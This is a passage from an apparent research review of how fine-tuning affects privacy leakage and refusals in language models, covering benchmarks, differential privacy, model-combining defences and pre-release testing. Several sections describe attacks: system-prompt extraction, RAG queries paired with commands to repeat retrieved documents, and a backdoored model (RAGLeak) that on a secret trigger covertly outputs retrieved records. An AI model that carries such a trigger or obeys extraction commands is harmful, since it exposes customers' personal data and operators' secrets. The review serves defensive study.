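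| Model | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning | Control error, before → after | Leakage rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41% | 6% → 75% | 100% → 96% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51% | 100% → 100% | 98% → 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 10% → 10% | 69% → 57% |

The most striking result is that GPT-4's control error rose after fine-tuning. In one story, a colleague could earn a bonus by revealing that a worker had once been tempted to falsify results. Asked whether the colleague may do so, the original model answered no, while a fine-tuned one agreed because businesses exist to make money. But GPT-4's written responses had revealed the secret in every case even before fine-tuning, so its worse judgement couldn't produce more leaks on this test. The Llama models were at or near the maximum on both measures from the start. Mistral's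 leakage rate fell, even though it answered 74 of the 100 harmful requests.

Shetty and colleagues conclude that training on drunk language consistently makes models less private. On these two measures, their figures support this only for GPT-4's stated judgement, not for its responses or for the other three models. GPT-4's increase doesn't come entirely from fine-tuning, since telling the original model to act drunk raised its control error to 54 percent. The fine-tuned models also had an extra instruction in their prompts.

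The refusal results have a different weakness, because the paper doesn't give the rates for the original models without any attack. An older handwritten attack had no success against Llama-2 or GPT-4, so those models probably had low rates to begin with, but the size of the increase is unknown. Much of the increase may have little to do with drunkenness. When the researchers fine-tuned the open models on ordinary conversations with typing errors added, Llama-2 answered 40 percent of the harmful requests, Llama-3.1 50 percent and Mistral 85 percent.

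None of these tests measures extraction from the weights. The secrets in ConfAIde are in the prompt, and the harmful requests don't call for any stored private information. The researchers didn't try to recover the drunk messages, although some may well contain personal details. The study therefore can't show whether a model with weaker refusals leaks more of its training data.

### Reasoning models and the models they resemble

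Developers often train chat models further to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) compared several such models with matched chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights. In the privacy test, each prompt contained the personal details of five people and a request for one person's details. Some prompts also included three examples of someone answering such requests, or three examples of someone refusing.

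The table gives the average leakage rate for the chat models and for two kinds of reasoning model, one trained on written examples of reasoning (supervised fine-tuning) and the other on the output of a stronger reasoning model (distillation).

| Examples in the prompt | Chat models | Supervised fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.30% | 96.65% | 81.47% |
| Disclosures | 96.53% | 88.17% | 49.70% |
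| Refusals | 22.36% | 82.72% | 5.12% |

The examples of refusal kept leakage fairly low in the chat models but had much less effect after supervised fine-tuning. If a company relies on instructions or examples in the prompt to protect personal details, these protections could stop working when it changes the model. Supervised fine-tuning slightly reduced leakage when the examples showed disclosures but increased it in the other two settings, although Kini and colleagues describe its effect on privacy as a marginal gain.

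Distillation reduced leakage in all three settings, but in a separate comparison of chat and distilled models, the safety score on harmful requests fell from 80 to 20 percent. In *Privacy Collapse*, by contrast, privacy got worse while refusals barely changed. A high or low safety score is therefore not reliable evidence of how well a model protects private information.

The averages are hard to compare, partly because both groups of reasoning models are set against the same chat-model average, although only the distilled group includes a Llama model. The supervised models also behaved oddly elsewhere. The smallest was counted as refusing all 1,000 simple moral questions that called for "wrong" or "not wrong", which looks more like a failure to follow the required format than caution. If these models generally struggled to follow the prompt, they may have ignored the examples of refusal for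 the same reason. The test also treats every disclosure as a leak, even though a user who supplied the details might reasonably expect the model to repeat them.

### Private details in documents

Even models that have not been fine-tuned for a particular company can be poor at withholding personal data. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) inserted invented personal details into legal and medical documents and used six kinds of task to draw them out. In their September 2026 results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 4.5, withheld the details on 53.9 percent of prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so on 52.5 percent, and the weakest model on 15.7 percent. Newer models have since replaced some of these and could do better.

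Leakage depended heavily on how the request was worded. Models leaked the details 93.9 percent of the time on average when asked to paraphrase a document, but only 14.9 percent of the time when the request looked like a database query. GPT-5 leaked on 93.4 percent of the paraphrasing tasks and none of the database queries.

A model's general safety was again a poor guide to how well it protected private information. OpenAI's GPT-120B model handled 99.4 percent of harmful prompts safely but withheld personal details on only 33.1 percent of the privacy prompts. Paraphrasing requests contain no obvious sign of harmful intent, so a guardrail that relies on such signs has little to detect.

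A hospital clerk who asks a chatbot to reword a patient's record may expect the patient's name to remain in it. Under contextual integrity, keeping the name is a leak only if the clerk or the intended reader shouldn't have it. Deniz and colleagues count the targeted details as leaked whenever they appear in the answer, so the 53.9 percent doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed. The result does show that asking for a summary or paraphrase can get a model to reveal details it tends to refuse to give when asked directly.

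The study compares different models but doesn't test any of them before and after fine-tuning. Its results still suggest that fine-tuning could do more harm on database queries than on paraphrasing. Leakage from paraphrasing is already so high that weaker guardrails could hardly increase it, while leakage from database queries is low enough to rise a lot. The retailer's order lookup is more like a database query than a paraphrasing task.

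### System prompts and retrieved documents

A system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to a model. It may include internal policies, details of connected tools or even a password, which doesn't belong there. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study that found 92.2 percent of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to system-prompt extraction. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning by their owners can't explain the high rate.

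These attacks work because models don't reliably give the operator's instructions priority over the user's. Fine-tuning could weaken that priority just as it can weaken refusals. But when over 90 percent of systems are already vulnerable, the number of vulnerable systems would barely change, so researchers would have to measure how many attempts an attack takes or how much of the prompt it recovers.

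In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step adds company documents to the prompt, and the model can leak those too. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that receives a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes a particular patient's details in its answer. An attacker can cause such a leak deliberately by asking a question that retrieves the right documents and adding a command to repeat them.

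These attacks combine a question that retrieves documents with a command that tells the model to repeat them. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the two parts separately. Across six attacks and fourteen models, total leakage was close to the product of their contributions. For example, if an attacker's questions retrieve 40 percent of a company's documents and the model repeats half of what it receives, the attacker obtains about 20 percent. If fine-tuning made the model repeat three quarters, the total would rise to about 30 percent, even though the search step hadn't changed.

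The same study found that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more. Greater faithfulness to the retrieved documents could also increase leakage. Companies often fine-tune models to improve these abilities, so a fine-tuned model could leak more even if it refuses as often as before. This is inferred from comparisons between models, which may differ in other relevant ways.

Deliberate tampering can have a much larger effect. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes a model that answers normally until it receives a secret trigger, then outputs the retrieved documents in a disguised form that the attacker can decode. In one case, the attacker recovered most of an email, including phone numbers and a physical address unrelated to the question. Goel and colleagues trained models to lose their privacy judgement only when a trigger word appeared. Both attacks require someone to plant the behaviour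 in advance, so they don't show what happens after ordinary fine-tuning.

None of these studies measured how much of a system prompt or a company's retrieved documents a model disclosed before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and such a comparison is hard to find elsewhere. This comparison should be easier to run than the equivalent test for training data, because the researchers would know exactly what was in the model's prompt. The PrivacyLens results come closest, since some of the scenarios involve notes or emails the assistant has retrieved. But they measure whether a model rates sharing one detail as acceptable, whereas an attacker would want the whole document.

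## Defences and which cause each one addresses

Most defences address only one cause of leakage. Keeping customer records out of the model's weights doesn't restore lost refusals, and a model that refuses every harmful request can still put private details into an ordinary email. Researchers usually use harmful requests to test methods for preserving refusals, and seldom measure their effect on leaks of private data.

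### Cleaner data and fewer passes

The simplest way to stop a model memorising personal details is to remove them from the fine-tuning data. However, automatic tools miss some details, and the surrounding text can reveal the ones they remove. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers reconstructed removed details from their context with high accuracy.

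Removing duplicates and making fewer passes over the data both reduce how often the model trains on a record. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models completed most passages after four passes but almost none after one. Removing duplicates protects a customer less if they describe the same problem in five differently worded tickets, because a tool that looks for copies will keep all five.

Even a single pass through the training data can cause some leakage. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a set-up in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Four participants trained Llama models on Enron emails, using each email once. Given the first 80 percent of an email, the version with 8 billion weights reproduced the rest almost perfectly in 0.4 percent of cases during the first ten rounds of training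 and 1.5 percent during the last ten.

In a manual check of the best 30 percent of the reconstructions, 44 of 118 personal details were correct after the final round, compared with 14 of 84 after the third. Some of the correct details may not come from the single pass, because the Enron archive may have been in Llama's pretraining data and the start of an email often contains names that recur at the end.

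### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, one possible outcome is a model that gives a particular customer's account number when asked. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The term δ is a tiny extra probability that the bound allows.

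Suppose a nine-digit account number appears in one ticket. A model trained without that ticket would guess the number about once in a billion attempts. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on the ticket can raise the chance to at most 7.4 in a billion, plus δ. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3 in a million. Even a loose setting such as ε = 8 therefore protects a detail that is very hard to guess, as long as δ is also very small. Details that are easy to guess get much less protection. If a model trained without the ticket would name the customer's city correctly 10 percent of the time, ε = 2 allows training on the ticket to raise that to as much as 74 percent.

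The definition also limits an attacker who wants to know whether a record was in the training data at all. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) gives this limit as

e^ε P_FA + P_MD ≥ 1 − δ

where P_FA is the chance of a false alarm and P_MD is the chance of missing a record that was there. If the attacker accepts false alarms 1 percent of the time, ε = 2 means that they miss at least 92.6 percent of the records, ignoring δ. With ε = 8, the inequality sets no limit at that false alarm rate. A loose budget could protect a customer's account number without hiding the fact that they had contacted the company.

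The differential privacy guarantee depends on what the company counts as one record. If it counts each ticket separately, a customer with three tickets gets a weaker bound, because the factor e^ε becomes e^(3ε). For ε = 2, the factor rises from about 7.4 to about 403, and δ grows too. The company could count a customer's whole history as one record, but it would then need more noise for the same ε.

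Training normally averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights accordingly. The private version changes that average to

g̃ = (1/B) [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σCz]

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i, B is the batch size, C is a limit on the gradient's length, σ sets the amount of noise and z is random noise from a normal distribution. Shortening the long gradients stops an unusual record from changing the weights much more than the others do. The noise then hides most of the effect it still has. A large batch spreads the noise over many examples, but a retailer with a few thousand tickets can't use very large batches, so it has to accept a less accurate model or a weaker guarantee.

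Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, planted a secret code in the fine-tuning data of two GPT-2 models. Without differential privacy, full fine-tuning made a model reproduce the whole planted sentence. Even a fairly loose privacy budget greatly reduced this memorisation. The formal guarantee can't explain this reduction, because it covered single samples and the researchers had planted roughly 90 copies. Clipping the gradients and adding noise evidently gave more protection than the guarantee covered.

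Studies of newer models disagree about how much differential privacy reduces performance. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), it reduced leakage of personal data more consistently than the other methods tested on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, with little loss of task performance. Some leakage remained under stronger attacks. Guo and colleagues also found less leakage in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, but the models learned the training data less well. When they reduced the noise, the models learned more and leaked more.

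### What private fine-tuning leaves exposed

Differentially private fine-tuning doesn't protect pretraining data, because the guarantee covers only the records used for fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that calling a model fine-tuned this way "private" can create a false sense of security. Google's researchers instead applied differential privacy throughout pretraining, producing a model with 1 billion weights, ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They used batches of about 518,000 text sequences to spread the noise that differential privacy adds across enough examples.

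Researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples and compared its next 50 with the original. They found no memorised text, even when they allowed small differences. But the privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, so it is weaker for personal details repeated across many web pages.

The model is also much less capable, scoring 11.2 percent on a trivia test, compared with 39.8 percent for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of about the same size. The team compares its overall ability to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that the model stated a higher share of false facts than every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison. A company that wants a capable support agent is unlikely to start from this model.

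Differential privacy doesn't preserve refusals either. It limits the effect of each record, but thousands of records with the same effect can still weaken refusals together. If most of the retailer's tickets push the model towards answering every request, removing one ticket changes almost nothing, so the model can learn to answer every request without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover private information in a prompt, because that information doesn't have to be in the weights.

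Unlearning is another way to reduce memorisation of pretraining data, although the attacks described earlier often recovered supposedly deleted facts. Li and colleagues got somewhat more encouraging results against an attack that fine-tunes models on email addresses the models themselves generated. The attack raised recovery of real addresses from 42 to 63 percent in a model previously trained on them, but didn't raise it in a matched model not trained on them. It recovered far less after a form of unlearning that trains a model away from the unwanted answers. The result covers one attack on models with at most 4 billion weights, so it doesn't show that this kind of unlearning would stop a different attack.

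### Combining models trained on separate records

At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Segal and colleagues presented a defence based on near access-freeness. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) introduced this idea to limit the copying of copyrighted works. A company divides its records into two parts and fine-tunes a copy of the model on each. If a customer's records are all in one part, the other copy has never seen them. The company then combines the two copies' predictions. In the original definition, the combined model p is k-near access-free if

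p(y | x) ≤ e^k · qᵢ(y | x)

for every next token y and for both separate models, q₁ and q₂. If the model that never saw the record gives the next digit of an account number a low probability, the combined model can't give it a much higher one unless k is large.

A simple way to combine the models is to take the lower probability for each token and rescale the results so they add up to 1. This can fail when one model has memorised the answer. In an example from the ICML paper, q₁ gives the digit 0 a probability of 0.91 and every other digit 0.01, while q₂ gives all ten digits 0.1. The lower values are 0.1 for the digit 0 and 0.01 for each other digit. After rescaling, 0 has a probability of 0.53, so an attacker would still guess it.

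Segal and colleagues first divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, a kind of average. This turns q₁ into about 58 for the digit 0 and 0.64 for each other digit, and q₂ into 1 for every digit. Taking the lower value for each digit and rescaling now gives 0 a probability of only 0.15. The full method also keeps the resulting values for only the ten tokens where fine-tuning made the most important difference, and resets the rest to the original model's relative probabilities.

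The guarantee for the combined model r, compared with the model q that never saw the record, is

r(y | x) ≤ (t_r / t_q) · e^k · q(y | x)

where t_r and t_q are the geometric means of the two models' probabilities. For 99 percent of the prompts in one test, k was no more than 0.004, so e^k was almost 1. The researchers expect the ratio t_r / t_q to be small for most prompts, but it isn't always. The limit also applies to each token separately, so it becomes looser over a long number or passage. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that near access-free models can still allow verbatim copying, and notes that the original definition gives no guarantee against an attacker who uses many prompts.

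The measured results are strong. For the first row of the table, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 50 passes on invented names paired with ten-digit ID numbers, then tried to extract the numbers one token at a time.

| Test | Single fine-tuned model | Combined models | Text not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ID numbers recovered | 73% | under 0.1% | almost 0% |
| Average exposure of planted random words | 28 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
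| Next token predicted in maths abstracts | 84% | 46% | 38% |
| Next token predicted in code | 84% | 60% | 51% |

The combined models still predicted their training text somewhat better than new text, so they retained some trace of their training text. They predicted new text about as well as the single model did. But the single model had trained on only half the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a company would lose by combining models instead of training one on all the data.

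Generating each token requires three models: the two fine-tuned copies and the original. They can run at the same time. Training takes about as much compute as usual because each copy is trained on half the data. The company also has to control how the system selects its output, which would be difficult with a closed fine-tuning service.

Dividing real records is harder than dividing invented ones. The retailer would have to keep all of a customer's tickets in the same half, along with any relative's tickets that give the same address. Segal and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar methods still gave comparable protection when up to a third of the data overlapped. Their own method doesn't protect pretraining data, because both copies start from the same pretrained weights. It is also unlikely to preserve refusals if both halves of the data weaken them.

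### Preserving refusals

The two main ways to preserve refusals are to add safety examples to the fine-tuning data and to keep the weights close to those of the aligned model. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses both. In simplified form, the company minimises either

L_task(θ) + λL_safe(θ)

or

L_task(θ), subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ r

where L_task is the loss on the company's data, L_safe is the loss on safety examples, and λ sets how much those examples count. The aligned model's weights are θ₀, and r is the furthest that training may move from them. In either case, the model may learn the company's task less well.

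A company can also repeat safety training after fine-tuning. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) does this with safety examples generated by a language model. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain that service providers don't usually consider this, because doing so for every customer is expensive and may undo some of the customisation.

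These methods can work very well on harmful requests. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on harmful data raised attack success above 70 percent, while a method that protects the model's internal representation of refusal kept it near zero. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats lost refusals as a kind of forgetting and, to prevent it, adapts methods that help a model retain old skills. Both papers measure safety by how often the model gives harmful answers. A company can't assume that the same methods protect personal data, since the safety examples in Zhang and colleagues' backdoor experiment hardly affected extraction.

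Guo and colleagues measured leakage from a Llama model fine-tuned with a penalty for changes in its predicted probabilities, which limited how far it could move from its starting point. A stronger penalty reduced leakage of the fine-tuning data more, but the model also learned less from that data. Reduced memorisation probably explains the result better than preserved refusals, because the attack had the model continue emails.

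After fine-tuning, an aligned version of Llama with 8 billion weights still leaked private data, but less than the unaligned version. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, training a fine-tuned model to prefer some answers over others also reduced leakage of personal data, though in the smallest model it did so less than differential privacy. These results suggest that alignment can help with privacy, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from refusals.

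### Safety examples that cover privacy

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether general safety data protects privacy, in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on 1,000 examples in which sharing or keeping data was appropriate, such as preserving research data so that others could check a result. They then asked the models about situations that called for more care, such as handling the data of a mobile app's users. The share of answers that an automated judge rated seriously inappropriate rose from 0.2–2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent, depending on the model.

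Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably reduce the problem, even when they outnumbered the original training examples four to one. Adding 50 examples of good answers about privacy brought the rate back to about its original level. Putting good examples in the prompt also worked well, while a general instruction to consider the context lowered the rate by at most 6 percentage points.

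The 50 examples came from the same generated set as the test questions, so they may have helped more than a company's own examples would. The test also measured the advice models gave about handling data, not whether they disclosed a particular person's details. The result still gives the retailer a good reason to include privacy examples alongside general safety data. One example could show an agent giving a customer their own delivery address after checking who they are, but declining to give it to someone else.

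Goel and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of privacy judgement by changing the fine-tuning data. They removed the 10% of emotional conversations they scored as most damaging, or mixed cautious answers with the "helpful" ones. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost on PrivacyLens, as a percentage of their original accuracy.

| Model and training data | Change to the data | Loss without change | Loss with change |
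|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, emotional conversations | Remove worst tenth | 24.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, emotional conversations | Remove worst tenth | 20.4% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, "helpful" answers | Replace half with cautious answers | 98.1% | 65% |

More than half of the loss remained in every case. After mixing, GPT-4o-mini would still have been right in only about 29 percent of scenarios, compared with 84 percent before fine-tuning. Filtering helped more for the amount of data it removed, but its scores depend on a model's internal activity. A company that uses a closed model would therefore need an open-weight one to calculate them. Filtering might also remove examples the company needs, such as the emotional tickets that would teach the retailer's chatbot to handle upset customers.

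### Controls outside the model

Access control is the most dependable protection for documents and account records, because even a model with no guardrails can't disclose a record it never receives. The retailer's order system should check the identity of the logged-in customer and return only that customer's orders, whatever the model requests. Document search should likewise check the user's permissions before it adds anything to the prompt.

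Passwords and access keys shouldn't be in prompts. The software that runs the order lookup can hold the key and send the model only the result. Internal policies are harder to keep out, because the model may need them to answer correctly. The company should assume a determined user can read anything in the system prompt.

An output filter can block card numbers or addresses whether they came from the weights or the prompt. However, a filter that looks only for patterns can't tell whether an address belongs to the customer who asked for it, and it may miss information that the model has paraphrased or encoded. A filter works better if it can compare the reply with the records the user is allowed to see.

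A language model can catch sensitive information that fixed patterns miss. In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and Zhao (2025) use a few examples to teach a model to detect and redact sensitive information in reports on cyber threats. They found that this balanced privacy and usefulness better than tools that look for named people, places and organisations. But the same underlying model handles both detection and redaction, so fine-tuning could make the filter less reliable too.

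Limiting queries helps against attacks that need many attempts, such as the backdoor attack. Hiding token probabilities makes it harder for attackers to rank their guesses. Neither measure helps much when one ordinary question can make the model reveal a record in its prompt.

### Testing before and after fine-tuning

A company can compare the original model with the fine-tuned one before it releases the chatbot. For part of this test, it has to add invented customers to the fine-tuning data before training and leave similar invented ones out.

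| Where the data is | What to ask for | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Text and contact details published before the model's training ended | Similar material published later |
| Fine-tuning data | Details of invented customers planted in the tickets | Invented customers left out of the tickets |
| Prompt, memory or documents | An invented customer's record, requested by someone else | The same record, requested by its owner |

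To test whether pretraining data can be extracted, the company could run the Google team's 50-token test on widely copied public text, which the original developer probably trained on. It should also ask for contact details through the chat window, excluding any that follow an obvious pattern. Repeating the tests on material newer than the training data would show how often the model succeeds by guessing.

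Some invented customers should appear in one ticket and others in several, all with random details that are hard to guess. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measures both statistical signs of memorisation and actual extraction on the same sensitive records. It also cites evidence that average scores can hide serious leakage from a few records. The company should therefore record which customers' details it recovered, as well as the average. If it has access to the model's probabilities, it can also check for memorised details that the model doesn't reveal in chat.

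PrivacyLens and CIMemories can test how the model handles information in use, but the company should add test cases from its own business. In the retailer's tests, someone might ask where a former partner's parcel is going, or an employee might ask for a summary to send to a supplier. The tests should also include the same kinds of request from the owner of the record, because otherwise a chatbot that refuses everyone would appear to protect privacy perfectly.

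Both models should receive the same plain and adversarial prompts, with the system prompt and temperature the company will use in the finished product. The company should run the test once without external controls, to see what the model itself does, and again with them switched on. The test also needs enough attempts. If the true leakage rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1 percent and 300 attempts, that chance is about 5 percent, so a clean result can't rule out a rate a little below 1 percent. A skilled attacker may also find prompts the testers didn't try.

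The test results can help the company choose a defence. If the model reveals planted customers' details but handles records in its prompt as well as before, the company should first reduce memorisation, for example by removing more personal data or making fewer training passes. If the model starts sending records in its prompt to the wrong people but still refuses harmful requests, privacy examples are a better choice than general safety data. If refusals fall and leakage rises in all three places, restoring the refusals is a sensible first step, though only a comparison like the four-model experiment could show how much of the leakage was caused by their loss. The company should repeat the test on the repaired model and each time it trains on new tickets.
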